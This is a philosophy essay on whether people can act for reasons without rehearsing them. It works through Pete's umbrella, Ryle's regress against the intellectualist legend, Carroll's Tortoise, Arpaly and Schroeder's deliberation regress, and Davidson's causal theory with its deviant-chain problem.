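# Acting for reasons without explicit thought

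## What is it to act for a reason, and what would inner rehearsal add?

To act for a reason is to do something in light of some consideration. For example, someone might sell a car because they need the money, or leave a party early because the last train goes at eleven. Philosophers of action ask what makes it true that a person acted on one consideration rather than another, or on none at all. This is hard to answer partly because people sometimes go over their reasons before they act but much more often don't, and it is not obvious what the two kinds of case have in common. The answer also bears on whether animals, small children and machines ever act for reasons.

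Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, describes two people who act without stopping to think. Pete takes an umbrella because he sees thick clouds. Sue jumps into a river to save a drowning child. Probably neither deliberates, Pete perhaps because he acts out of habit and Sue because she has no time, but Schlosser holds that both act for a reason. He uses the cases for a slightly different purpose, to show that people take considerations about the world, not their own desires, as their reasons. Pete's case is more useful here because picking up an umbrella is so routine that it need not involve even a passing thought, whereas someone could insist that a thought flashed through Sue's mind as she ran.

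Both of them act intentionally, in that they mean to do what they do. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, bumping into the person behind me counts as my action if I do it because I am jumping clear of a car, but not if a dizzy spell causes it. An action can also be intentional under one description and not under another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, you intentionally turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar, which you do not do intentionally. Likewise, if Pete has taken the only umbrella in the house, he took it intentionally but did not mean to leave his wife without one.

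Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, whose work in the 1950s and 1960s still shapes the debate, held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. Maria Alvarez's *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* (2008) lists some cases that don't fit this view easily: doodling while on the phone, crossing and uncrossing one's legs, perhaps smashing a plate in a rage. People do not normally do these things for a reason, but they don't do them by accident either. Alvarez thinks the issue is largely one of definition. If "intentionally" means knowingly and voluntarily, the doodler acts intentionally, or is at least a borderline case, since she may hardly notice what her hand is doing. She does not act intentionally if the word means "for a reason". Alvarez adopts this narrow meaning for her own purposes, but the wide one has the advantage of leaving open whether the agent had a reason for any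 given intentional action.

### Normative, motivating and merely explanatory reasons

People use the word "reason" for several things. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is a consideration that an agent acts on, whether it is a good reason or a bad one. A merely explanatory reason explains the action but is not a consideration the agent acted on. For example, tiredness may explain why someone snapped at a friend.

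Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons all differ in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she has been unfaithful. She has not, so he has no normative reason to kill her, and infidelity would hardly have given him one. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity. The explanatory reason is the fact that he believes she has been unfaithful. That fact does not figure in his reasoning, because he is thinking about Desdemona and what he thinks she has done, not about his own beliefs.

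Philosophers disagree about whether Othello had a reason at all. Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, argues that reasons are facts, so someone who acts on a falsehood acts on a merely apparent reason. Other philosophers call the false proposition his reason. This dispute doesn't affect Pete's case, because the sky really is dark.

Alvarez's main point is that these are roles, and a single fact can fill several of them at once. A drop in temperature is a reason for anyone with tulips outside to bring them in. It may be the reason for which Mrs B brings in hers. It also explains why the tulips left outside died. But Alvarez also gives everyday examples in which what explains an action is not the agent's motivating reason. Fred gives a lot to charity because he is generous, but his generosity is not what he sees in favour of giving. Angie missed a party because she forgot about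 it, so she had no motivating reason for missing it.

"Out of habit" belongs with Fred's generosity. A neighbour who says that Pete always takes an umbrella when it looks like rain has offered a merely explanatory reason, and has so far left open whether Pete's motivating reason was the clouds. It may well have been. It is tempting to slide from "he did it out of habit" to "he did it for no reason", and that step needs an argument. (So does the opposite claim, that every habitual action has a motivating reason behind it.)

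### Did Pete think of his reason?

That depends on what thinking of a reason amounts to, and there are at least four candidates.

Pete could have deliberated, that is, considered what to do with the aim of settling it, but he doesn't. Schlosser's example of deliberation is Mona, who is wondering whether to spend a weekend in Paris and gives weight to the fact that she has never been there and to an exhibition at the Louvre.

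Pete might have had an occurrent thought, one that takes place at a given moment, without weighing anything. He glances up, thinks "rain", and reaches for the umbrella. Schlosser's description doesn't rule this out. Elsewhere in the paper, Schlosser contrasts Sue, who stops at a traffic light because she consciously notices that it is red, with Pete, who locks his front door on leaving and may notice nothing relevant to locking it. The umbrella case could be like either of these. It is harder to explain how Pete acts for a reason if no such thought occurs, and he registers the clouds and reaches for the umbrella while thinking about a phone call he has to make. If he acts for a reason even then, he also does so when the thought of rain occurs to him.

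Standing attitudes are beliefs, desires and intentions that a person has without currently thinking of them. Pete, for example, believes even when asleep that umbrellas keep off rain. He surely has that belief at the door, but it is less obvious than it seems that he also has a standing desire to stay dry. Schlosser accepts that Alinka, who studies literature and goes to evening classes because she wants to become a famous writer, has a standing desire. But he doubts that every habit involves one. Joe, who gets himself a Martini out of habit, might have no relevant standing desire. A defender of such desires could answer that Pete would soon leave the umbrella at home if he stopped minding the wet, and that a standing desire need be no more than that. How far this answer resolves the disagreement depends on one's theory of desire.

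Finally, Pete might take the clouds as a reason, that is, treat them as favouring the umbrella. Schlosser thinks he does, and that this requires no thought about reasons as such: "we usually reason with reasons, not about them." Philosophers disagree about what it is to take a consideration as a reason. Some think it is believing that the consideration is a reason, while others think it is closer to perception, in that the consideration seems to be a reason. Schlosser thinks it rests on a disposition to offer the consideration when a justification is called for. Someone thinking about a phone call could meet any of these conditions, though some more easily than others.

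Inner rehearsal, unlike all this background, is going over one's reasons in occurrent thought, in words or otherwise, before or while acting. Mona's deliberation is an example, and so is silently telling oneself "better take it, it's going to pour". Pete does not rehearse his reasons in the hard version of his case.

If Pete did rehearse a reason to himself, that would not settle what his reason for acting was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons gives the example of someone who hoovers early in the morning. She won't have time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may see both considerations as reasons to hoover now and still act on only one of them. Even if she recited both to herself as she plugged the machine in, it would remain a question which of them got her to do it. (Davidson used this possibility to argue that the reason a person acts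 on must be a cause of the action.) So rehearsing a consideration is not enough to make it one's motivating reason. Whatever does make it so in her case might be present in Pete's without any rehearsal.

### Intention, reason and understanding

We can ask whether Pete took the umbrella intentionally, whether he took it for a reason, and whether he understood what he was doing. These are separate questions, because in other cases their answers differ. They are easy to treat as one question in Pete's case because the answer to each is plausibly yes.

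The doodler knows that she is doodling, and can say so if asked, but she isn't doing it for a reason. Alvarez describes a related case in *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions*, in which Andrew gives back some stolen property simply because he feels like it. That he felt like it is a reason why he did it, but there need be no reason for which he did it. So an agent can act voluntarily, knowing full well what it is doing, and still have no motivating reason.

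Someone can also act for a purpose before understanding how the action serves it. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, imagines Ayesha, who surprises herself by kissing Tom in order to console him. She has no doubt about her purpose, but at first she doesn't know why a kiss should console him, whether because of the softness of her lips or the show of solidarity. Similarly, someone who sees that the last bus is about to leave and breaks into a run may be unable to say whether she was running to reach the bus before it left or so that the driver would see her and wait. She may have felt only dismay at the thought of missing it.

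Butterfill concludes that actions of this sort are purposive and reasonable, but he declines to say that people do them for reasons. He reserves that phrase for actions that happen partly because the agent is aware of her reasons as reasons. Those reasons need not be foremost in her mind. Typically, people who act for reasons feel that what they are doing is reasonable and know that they could explain themselves if they had to. Pete can meet that standard while thinking about his phone call. Ayesha doesn't meet it at first, but she does a moment later, while still kissing Tom, once she has worked out why it should help. So even on this fairly demanding view, Pete needs a kind of awareness of his reasons, which he can have without rehearsing them.

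### Absent rehearsal and hidden rehearsal

Suppose a neighbour watches Pete leave the house on two cloudy mornings. On Monday he silently tells himself that it will rain by noon and that he has his good coat on, and he takes the umbrella. On Tuesday he takes the umbrella while thinking about a phone call, without rehearsing any reasons. The neighbour sees the same thing both times because Monday's rehearsal happened in Pete's head.

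Neither Pete's silence nor his sensible behaviour shows whether he rehearsed anything. Asking him may not help much, since "it looked like rain" would be a natural answer either way.

The distinction also matters to the philosophical argument. Pete is a counterexample to the claim that acting for a reason requires rehearsal only if he really didn't rehearse. A defender of the claim can always say that Pete did rehearse, but too quickly to remember it. The defender then needs some evidence for the extra thought. If it doesn't affect what Pete does, remembers or reports, it is hard to see what it explains that his standing beliefs and his view of the sky don't.

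Someone who doesn't rehearse his reasons may still be able to bring them to mind. On Tuesday Pete doesn't think about the fact that umbrellas keep off rain, but he easily could. A person whose action came from an attitude she couldn't bring to mind, however hard she tried, would be in a stranger position, and a theory might well imply that Pete acts for a reason and that she doesn't.

### The purely deliberative view

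The simplest theory that would exclude Pete is that people act for reasons when, and only when, their actions result from conscious deliberation about what to do. Schlosser calls this the pure version of the deliberative model and knows of no one who holds it. He names Stephen Darwall, G. F. Schueler and Berent Enç as philosophers who take deliberation as a plausible starting point, but the pure view is psychologically implausible because people do so many things for reasons without deliberating first. It may also lead to a regress, since deliberating is itself something people do for reasons.

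Still, the view easily explains how acting for a reason differs from merely being driven by an urge, and any replacement should try to do the same. Someone who deliberates treats considerations as counting for or against an action, whereas a person can want something badly and see nothing to be said for it. Without deliberation, the difference needs another basis. Schlosser points to psychological evidence that factors people are unaware of can influence their choices. Such factors explain what a person does, but they are not considerations in the light of which she does it. On Tuesday Pete isn't thinking about the clouds either, so a theory has to explain why they are his motivating reason and not just a trigger that sets his arm moving.

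In an example of Butterfill's, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. She may like lilies, or she may just appreciate being given flowers. Either fact would justify the purchase, and philosophers disagree about what determines which one was his reason. Those Butterfill calls Mentalists say it depends on the content of the mental state Ashwin acts on, such as a belief that she likes lilies. Teleologists say it depends on the function of the action, so her liking lilies is his reason if that is a condition for his action to achieve its purpose in the normal way. The two camps may agree about which consideration explains the purchase and still disagree about what makes it the explanation. Butterfill thinks they are describing two different kinds of action. Neither account, in its basic form, requires Ashwin to say anything to himself.

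Philosophers who explain action by its mental causes often add that the relevant attitudes need not be conscious at the time. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency, few of them would accept that all of a person's actions might be caused by attitudes that are not conscious. Philosophers have seldom asked which actions require conscious thought, or whether the attitudes behind the rest must at least be accessible to the agent.

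## Could every reasoned action be preceded by reasoning?

Thinking about what to do is itself something people do. If people always think before they act for a reason, then they should also have to think before they think for a reason, and it is hard to see how anyone could get started. This problem does not depend on how often people notice themselves thinking.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this argument in a 1945 address and developed it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). The book attacks what Ryle calls the intellectualist legend, the idea that a person who acts intelligently always first considers a proposition about what to do, such as a rule or a maxim, and then carries it out. In Ryle's words, he "must preach to himself before he can practise." On this view, a chef recites the recipe to himself before cooking, and a hero listens to an inner moral imperative before swimming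 out to a drowning man. Schlosser's Sue would have to do the same on the river bank, though very quickly.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle's main objection runs as follows.

1. Suppose that nobody acts intelligently without first considering a proposition about what to do, and considering it intelligently.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
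3. So anyone who considers a proposition intelligently must first have intelligently considered another one, about what to consider.
4. The same goes for that earlier act of considering, and for the one before it, without end.
5. Nobody can get through an endless series of such acts before doing something.
6. So if the supposition were true, nobody would ever do anything intelligently. People do, so it is false.

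Ryle supports the second step by describing two ways the hero's thinking could go wrong. The hero could call to mind any of thousands of maxims, and if he thinks of a cooking recipe or a rule of logic instead of one that fits his situation, his thinking is silly. He can also go wrong once he has the right maxim, because maxims are general and his situation is particular. A soldier can accept all of Clausewitz's strategic principles and still be a poor general if he can't apply them. A further maxim about how to apply maxims wouldn't help, since he would have to apply that one too.

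The regress remains even if Pete rehearsed his reasons for taking the umbrella too quickly to remember doing it. An endless series of thoughts never finishes, however quick they are, unless each takes a fraction of the time of the one before, and nobody thinks brains work like that.

Ryle also has examples that don't depend on the regress. Witty people make good jokes but can't say what rules they follow in making them. People reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down rules for doing so. These cases count against the claim that people acting intelligently first consider the rules they follow. They are less effective against the weaker claim that the agent first considers some relevant fact, since a comedian may well think about who is in the room before joking.

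In the 1945 address, Ryle discussed the reply that perhaps the agent knows the rules implicitly and needn't spell them out, which he called a "not unfashionable shuffle". According to *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context* (Kremer 2017), he objected that this cannot explain why people who explicitly acknowledge the rules sometimes still perform stupidly. That may be right, but it is separate from the regress objection. The shuffle does stop the regress, because knowing something implicitly isn't an act and so doesn't need another act before it. However, it also gives up the claim that the agent first considers anything.

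Philosophers disagree about whether anyone actually believed the legend. Jason Stanley, in his 2011 book *Know How*, finds it so absurd that he suspects Ryle of attacking a straw man. Kremer disagrees, and names G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing as philosophers who defended something very like it in print. He also quotes H. H. Price, who wrote in 1933 that "There is no such thing as unintelligent action." But Price held that practical activity includes intellectual activity, which is not quite the same as saying that the intellectual part comes first.

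Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, found that Stanley also misquotes Ryle. Ryle writes that people commonly express "this point" by saying that an intelligent agent is thinking what he is doing while he does it. Stanley's quotation has "the intellectualist point" instead, which makes Ryle seem to reject the everyday saying. But "this point" is Ryle's own view that an intelligent agent applies standards, whereas a well-regulated clock merely meets them. So Ryle agrees that intelligent people think what they are doing, and only denies that the thinking is a separate act that comes first. In one of his later examples, a soldier who obediently fixes his bayonet does one thing in an obedient way, rather than first complying in his mind and then fixing the bayonet.

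All this concerns acting intelligently, which is not the same as acting for a reason, since people often do stupid things for reasons. Small (2017) points out in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How* that Ryle discusses intelligence, voluntariness and motives in separate chapters. A regress about reasons needs its own version of the second step, on which considering what to do is something people do for reasons, not just something they do well or badly.

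### Chess moves and volitions

A volition is an act of will, and some philosophers have thought that what a person does is only to her credit or discredit if she willed it. Weatherson (2017), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, uses a regress against this idea. He calls an action volitional if a volition to perform that very action comes before it. The following claims then generate a regress:

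1. Only volitional actions are open to assessment as intelligent or stupid, praiseworthy or blameworthy.
2. Forming a volition is open to assessment in this way.
3. Some public actions, such as moving a piece in chess, are open to assessment in this way.

If a chess move is open to assessment, a volition came before it. If that volition is also open to assessment, another volition came before it, and so on. Weatherson grants that it is hard to say exactly when a regress is impossible, but like most people in this debate, he assumes that one of the claims leading to this regress must be rejected.

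Weatherson keeps both the claim about chess and the claim about forming volitions, the latter because chess players differ in how well they form them. Suppose two players make the same excellent move. One has noticed a tempting reply and worked out that it fails, while the other never saw the reply and has no answer when her opponent plays it. The first player chose her move more intelligently. A third player, who began her analysis by thinking about a recipe for rice pudding, chose less intelligently than either.

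So Weatherson gives up the claim that only volitional actions are open to assessment. He also mentions a separate counterexample, forgetting a friend's birthday, which is blameworthy even though people rarely will it. This example is weaker than the chess cases because someone could say that forgetting isn't an action. Weatherson admits that his argument is quick and probably won't persuade anyone already committed to the other side.

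Someone who explains action by acts of will can reply that volitions need not themselves be willed. This could mean that volitions simply occur and cannot be assessed. But then it is hard to say what the first chess player did better. The credit might belong to her analysis rather than the resulting volition, but analysing a position is also something she does, so on this theory she would have to will that too.

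The reply could also mean that willing is active by nature, so a volition is open to assessment without an earlier volition, while a hand movement needs one. This view is coherent and stops the regress, but it makes volitions an exception to the claim that only volitional actions are open to assessment. And if Pete wills to take the umbrella because of the clouds, he wills it for a reason, although no earlier act of will made that so. A theory of volitions might therefore explain what makes Pete's movement an action but still need another account of what makes the clouds his reason.

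Weatherson makes a second set of claims, about knowledge. They involve triggering a representation, which roughly means calling up something one knows, whether or not one notices doing so.

1. Before someone acts intelligently, she must trigger a representation of something relevant that she knows.
2. Triggering a representation well is itself an intelligent action.
3. Some public actions, such as chess moves, are intelligent.

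Stanley gives up the claim that triggering is an intelligent action. He says it happens automatically, and can go well or badly without being intelligent or stupid. Weatherson gives up the claim that intelligent action requires prior triggering. In his example, Billy asks Suzy whether Jill's party will be a success. Jill is a good host, but she has invited Jack, and parties with Jack are rarely successes. After a little thought, Suzy recalls that Jack is out of town, so she predicts the party will go well. Weatherson thinks it was smart of her to consider Jack, and that it would have been stupid to consider an alien invasion.

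I suspect most people would talk the way Weatherson does here. But Stanley's reply looks better once the question is about reasons. Even if it was smart of Suzy to think of Jack, she need not have thought of him for a reason. He may just have come to mind. So a theory could require that a relevant fact come to mind before anyone acts for a reason without facing a regress, as long as people don't have to bring that fact to mind for a reason.

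### The Tortoise's notebook

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a similar puzzle about inference, in a short dialogue called *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two premises about a triangle:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles wants him to conclude Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise says that he accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept that Z follows from them. So Achilles asks him to accept that as well, and the Tortoise obligingly has it written down as a further premise:

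- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C but still won't accept Z. Achilles needs him to accept D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D too. Each new premise makes the list longer without getting him to accept Z, because a reasoner can get from the longer list to Z only by making the same kind of step that the Tortoise refused to make at first.

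The usual lesson is that accepting a rule is different from reasoning in accordance with it. A rule added to the list of premises is one more thing to reason from, so at some point a reasoner has to go from premises to conclusion without first considering a premise to the effect that she may. Weatherson agrees with Stanley that it goes too far to say that knowledge is inert and that only some further skill gets anyone to a conclusion, since knowing something may partly consist in being disposed to act and reason on it. On that view, it is doubtful that the Tortoise really believes C, even if C is written in the notebook.

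This applies even to people who deliberate. Mona thinks about the exhibition at the Louvre and concludes that she will go to Paris. If the exhibition is her reason, she has drawn that conclusion for a reason. She could have first considered whether the exhibition supports going, but then she would have drawn a conclusion about that, also for a reason. At some point she responds to a consideration without first deliberating about whether to.

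### Past, present and merely possible deliberation

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder published a general version of the argument in 2012. They start from the premise that deliberation, whether about what to do or what to believe, is a voluntary activity, and that people do it for reasons, as they do other voluntary activities. Mona might deliberate tonight because the cheap tickets are about to sell out. Suppose that an activity is done for reasons only because it is related in a certain way to an act of deliberation. Then Mona's deliberating must be related in that way to a further act of deliberation. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that this leads to infinite regresses or related problems, whether the further deliberation is present, past or merely possible.

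On the first view, which appeals to present deliberation, Mona books the trip for a reason because she is deliberating about it or has just finished. If she also deliberates for a reason, that deliberation has to come from deliberation about whether and how to deliberate, and so on. This is Ryle's regress with reasons in place of intelligence. Saying that all the deliberating happens at once doesn't help, because she would then have to do infinitely many things at the same time.

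Past deliberation looks more promising because it fits habits, but it can't explain how a person's first deliberation could be done for a reason. Suppose Pete thought about umbrellas years ago and settled on a policy, and he acts for a reason today because of what he thought then. If he deliberated for reasons then, on this account he must have deliberated even earlier. But Pete was once a baby, so if he has ever deliberated, there was a first time, and no earlier deliberation could have made it something he did for a reason.

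Pete's ability to deliberate doesn't explain why he took the umbrella for a reason, even if he would have decided to take it had he deliberated. This proposal is harder to refute than one requiring actual deliberation, because merely possible deliberation takes no time. Nor is it obviously a problem that the possibilities are infinite, since someone who can add one to any number can do infinitely many sums. But if Pete took the umbrella for a reason only because of deliberation he could have done, and that deliberation would have been for reasons only because of another possible deliberation, and so on, then nothing explains why any of them would be done for a reason.

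Merely possible deliberation also faces a problem that doesn't depend on a regress. If the woman who hoovers early deliberated, she would probably mention both her busy afternoon and the annoying neighbour. This doesn't tell us which of them got her to hoover. Even if the right sort of imaginary deliberation would bring out only the consideration that moved her, it would do so because that consideration was already moving her. The possible deliberation would then be evidence of her reason, not what makes it her reason.

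Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people must be able to respond to reasons through processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary, and that deliberation itself depends on these processes. They still think deliberation is a very valuable tool that helps people think and act for good reasons in difficult situations, but they think people use it by relying on abilities they already have.

Alvarez's doodler gives some reason to doubt the premise that people do all voluntary things for reasons. Perhaps some deliberation is like doodling, and Mona just finds herself mulling over Paris. I think the argument survives if it focuses on how deliberation ends rather than how it begins. Even if Mona had no reason to start thinking about Paris, she decided to go because of the exhibition. An opponent would have to say that she did not make this decision for a reason, but that it still makes booking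 the trip something she does for a reason. That is possible, but odd for anyone who thinks reasons guide action through deliberation.

Arpaly and Schroeder make a similar regress argument in *In Praise of Desire*. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sees some merit in the argument but calls it "somewhat inconclusive", because regress arguments are hard to establish and opponents have several defences.

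Peter Railton raised a related worry in 2004 about Christine Korsgaard's requirement that a person who acts for a reason must recognise it as a reason and be moved by that recognition. The requirement is meant to ensure that the action is the agent's own doing, and not just something her beliefs and desires bring about in her. Pete's belief about the clouds and his wish to stay dry, for example, might simply have conditioned him to reach for the umbrella. Adding that he recognises a reason to take it doesn't obviously help, since he might have been conditioned to recognise that too. If he must then recognise that his recognition is well founded, the same doubt applies again. This regress comes from the assumption that nothing that merely happens in Pete can count as his own response to a reason, and not from how long thinking takes. The natural way out is to give up that assumption.

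### Using knowledge without considering it

The best-known reply to Ryle goes back to a passage Carl Ginet published in 1975. Ginet knows that he can open the door by turning the knob and pushing. He uses this knowledge automatically whenever he leaves the room, without putting it into words in his mind or out loud.

Stanley and Timothy Williamson relied on this point in 2001 to defend the view that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is so. They took Ryle to assume that using knowledge of a fact requires contemplating a proposition, and that doing anything requires using knowledge of how to do it. The regress stops if contemplating is a separate deliberate act, because Ginet's door example shows that people can use knowledge without it. It also stops if contemplating can be automatic, because contemplating may then always take place but, like digesting food, isn't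 something we need to know how to do.

This may be a good defence of their view about knowledge, but it can't support the claim that reasoning always comes before reasoned action, because it depends on that claim being false. Ryle and his critics agree that Ginet can open the door without first considering how, but disagree about what that ability consists in.

Small accepts what Ginet says about the door but thinks it doesn't answer Ryle's real question. Someone may know that she could open a door by turning the knob, by kicking it, or by ordering a subordinate to open it. This knowledge doesn't explain why she sensibly picks the knob, or why she turns it gently when someone who didn't know her own strength might rip it off. Stanley leaves these matters to automatic mechanisms. Small objects that the intelligence of the action is then no longer the agent's. He cites Harry Frankfurt, who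 pointed out that an agent's guidance of her movements can't be another of her actions, because that would start another regress, but also that some guidance isn't hers at all. For example, when the light fades, it is a mechanism in her body that widens her pupils, not she herself. Small thinks nobody has yet explained guidance in a way that avoids both problems. If he is right, Stanley still has to explain it, but so does everyone else who thinks that Ginet opens the door for a reason. Bringing back the prior act of considering would only bring back the regress.

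### How much the regress establishes

Some acting for reasons, in a broad sense that includes thinking and deciding for reasons, therefore involves no prior reasoning. The argument assumes that people sometimes act for reasons, that their reasoning is itself done for reasons, and that they can't complete an endless series of reasonings. It doesn't establish which activities involve no prior reasoning.

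Someone could retreat to the view that deliberation is the only exception, and that every bodily action done for a reason still needs deliberation before it. Ian Gallie made a version of this point against Ryle in 1948. As Kremer reports, Gallie distinguished the claim that acting intelligently consists in acting on an intelligent thought from the claim that practical acts are in fact intelligent only when they result from one. He thought the regress refuted the first claim, which he considered too silly to need refuting, but not the second, because a claim about practical acts need not extend to thoughts. Kremer answers that Ryle was attacking the first claim, and that real philosophers held it.

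I think Gallie was right about the logic, because the regress alone doesn't show that Pete can take his umbrella for a reason without deliberating, let alone that most reasoned action is like that. Arpaly and Schroeder say that non-deliberative responses to reasons are everywhere once we see that they must exist, but that further claim depends on cases like Pete's umbrella and Ginet's door. The regress makes the claim easier to accept. If Mona can go from the exhibition to a decision without deliberating about that move, we need a reason to think Pete can't go from the clouds to the umbrella in the same way.

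The regress also doesn't show that Pete can respond to the clouds without representing them. He may need to see them, or to believe that it will rain, and neither is an act of reasoning. The regress doesn't even rule out that a conscious thought has to come first. If the thought "rain" strikes him as he glances up, having it isn't something he does for a reason, so no earlier thought is necessary. A theory that requires such a thought every time avoids Ryle's regress, but it must still explain the case where Pete takes the umbrella with his mind on a phone call.

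## How can a reason guide an action that nobody is thinking about?

Pete can take the umbrella because of the clouds while thinking about a phone call, not rain. Davidson proposes that Pete's desire to stay dry and his belief that the umbrella will keep him dry together cause him to take it. They can do this while he is thinking about the call. But tiredness and nerves also affect what people do without their thinking about it, so a causal theory has to explain which kind of causing makes an action something the agent does for a reason.

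### A desire and a belief as causes

Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) collects the papers in which he developed this theory, starting in 1963. At that time many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the debate, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not give a cause of his kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone to overturn that consensus.

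On Davidson's theory, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He calls the attitude and the belief together the agent's primary reason. Pro attitudes include desires, urges, moral principles, economic prejudices and passing fancies. They even include a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, had by someone who never thinks it would be worth doing. Some critics doubt that acting on such a yen is acting for a reason.

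A primary reason is therefore a pair of mental states, whereas Pete's motivating reason is that it looks like rain. A causal theorist can accommodate this difference. Even Alvarez, who takes reasons to be facts, accepts in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality* (2016) that nobody can act for the reason that it looks like rain without believing, knowing or somehow accepting that it does. The causal theorist can then say that the look of the sky is Pete's reason because his belief about it helped cause his action.

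The main argument for bringing in causes is that people can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. In one of Davidson's examples, someone who poisons Charles wants both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. Either desire would make sense of the poisoning, but perhaps only one made the poisoner do it. Capraru's *Why are people often rational?* gives another example, in which Amelie would like to see both Carol and Steve in Chicago, but makes the trip only to see Carol. Davidson thinks the natural explanation for acting on only one of two desires is that it caused the action and the other didn't.

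Davidson was arguing against philosophers such as A. I. Melden, who thought that an action's setting could explain it without causes. In Melden's example, a driver coming up to a turn knows that he ought to signal, knows how to, and raises his arm. In that setting, raising his arm makes sense as signalling. Davidson replies that this shows only that the driver had a reason to raise his arm, since he might have been waving to a friend.

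This argument is more of a challenge than a proof. Davidson says that, "failing a satisfactory alternative", the best argument for his scheme is that it alone promises to explain the connection between reasons and actions. If there is another good way to say which reason Amelie acted on, the argument is much weaker.

### Causes that nobody notices

One objection to Davidson is that beliefs and desires are states, and only events can be causes. He answers that people cite states as causes all the time, as when they say that a plate broke because it had a crack. However, a cracked plate can sit in a cupboard for years, so something else must happen before it breaks. For the driver, that event is noticing that his turn is coming up.

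Davidson thinks his opponents missed events like this because they were looking for a mental event that the agent notices, such as a pang or a qualm. The theory requires only that the agent notice something, as Pete does when he sees the clouds. He doesn't also have to notice himself seeing them or think anything about them. His wish to stay dry and his beliefs about umbrellas were already there, like the crack in the plate. Sometimes people can't say why they acted when they did. Davidson compares this to a bridge that collapses because of a structural defect, where engineers may not know what finally set off the collapse but are sure that something did.

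In a 1978 paper, Davidson discusses a cook who adds sage to a stew to improve the taste. He denies that people reason their way to every intentional action, but he holds that the cook must have attitudes from which he could have concluded that adding sage was a good idea, if he had noticed them and hadn't been in a hurry. Schlosser takes this to mean that a disposition to reason from ends to means is arguably enough. This is slightly stronger than Davidson's claim, since someone can be able to draw a conclusion without being disposed to draw it.

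Davidson uses the possible reasoning only to describe how the cook's attitudes fit his action. Those attitudes are the reasons he acted on because they caused the action. He could have had the same attitudes and put in the sage because he mistook it for parsley, or because someone joggled his hand. Arpaly and Schroeder's regress argument counts against the proposal that the cook's reason depends on reasoning he never did, but Davidson isn't making that proposal.

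Suitable attitudes don't always have an effect. Davidson points out in a 1973 paper that someone can want something and believe that a certain action is the best way to get it, yet fail to connect the two. Most people have left the house without an umbrella on a day when they wanted to stay dry and could see the clouds. When Pete does connect the two, he does so without conscious reasoning, and Davidson's theory doesn't explain how.

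### The right movement, caused in the wrong way

The 1973 paper also contains the best-known problem for the theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This belief and desire so unnerve him that he loosens his hold. The belief and desire make sense of what happened and caused it, but he did not let go for a reason, or even intentionally.

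The climber's case involves a deviant causal chain, in which the right attitudes cause the right result in the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency contrasts it with a case of Roderick Chisholm's. A nephew plans to kill his uncle for the inheritance. While driving to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew is driving intentionally, and the deviation occurs only between his driving and the death. In the climber's case, it occurs between his attitudes and the movement of his hands, so he performs no action.

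David Armstrong proposed that events must roughly follow the route the agent had in mind. This seems to handle the case of the nephew, whose plan did not involve hitting a pedestrian. It doesn't handle the case of the climber, who got rid of the weight by the route he had in mind, loosening his hold. Requiring that his belief and desire first make him want to loosen his hold doesn't help either, since that want could also unnerve him.

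Davidson said that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action for it to be done for a reason. He still thought that reasons were causes, and that his theory gave a necessary condition for acting on them. But if "in the right way" only means "in the way that reasons cause actions", the theory doesn't explain what acting for a reason is. The problem is especially awkward for actions like Pete's, because he doesn't deliberate. When Mona decides to go to Paris, a causal theorist can at least say that the right way is through her deliberation. For Pete, we need some other way to distinguish him from a man who is so alarmed by the clouds that he flings out an arm and catches his hand in the umbrella's strap.

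### Guidance, content and competence

One repair is to consider how a movement continues as well as how it starts. It draws on a 1978 paper by Harry Frankfurt, who imagines a driver letting his car coast downhill. As Carter explains, the driver may never intervene, because he is satisfied with the car's speed and direction. He is still in control, because he would brake or steer if he needed to. For Frankfurt, behaviour is purposive if adjustments would compensate for interference, and purposive behaviour is action if the agent guides it. The widening of her pupils is not action, because a mechanism guides it instead.

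If the umbrella sticks in the stand, Pete gives it a tug, and he can do so while thinking about his phone call. The climber does not guide his hands in this way. If the rope had snagged on his glove, his trembling would not have freed it.

Frankfurt proposed guidance as an alternative to causal theories. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, also thinks philosophers should stop trying to defend those theories against deviant causal chains and start from the idea that control is what makes someone an agent. But causalists can use guidance too, by requiring that an intention guide the movement throughout.

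The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) describes a difficulty with this. Someone can use her right arm to push her paralysed left arm along a path. Her intention guides the left arm, but she isn't moving it in the ordinary sense. Alfred Mele suggested that an intention must control a movement without going through another of the agent's actions. But people normally move their arms by contracting their muscles, and on Davidson's view contracting them is also an action, because it is intentional under the description "doing something that causes the arm to move". Mele's condition would then exclude most ordinary movements.

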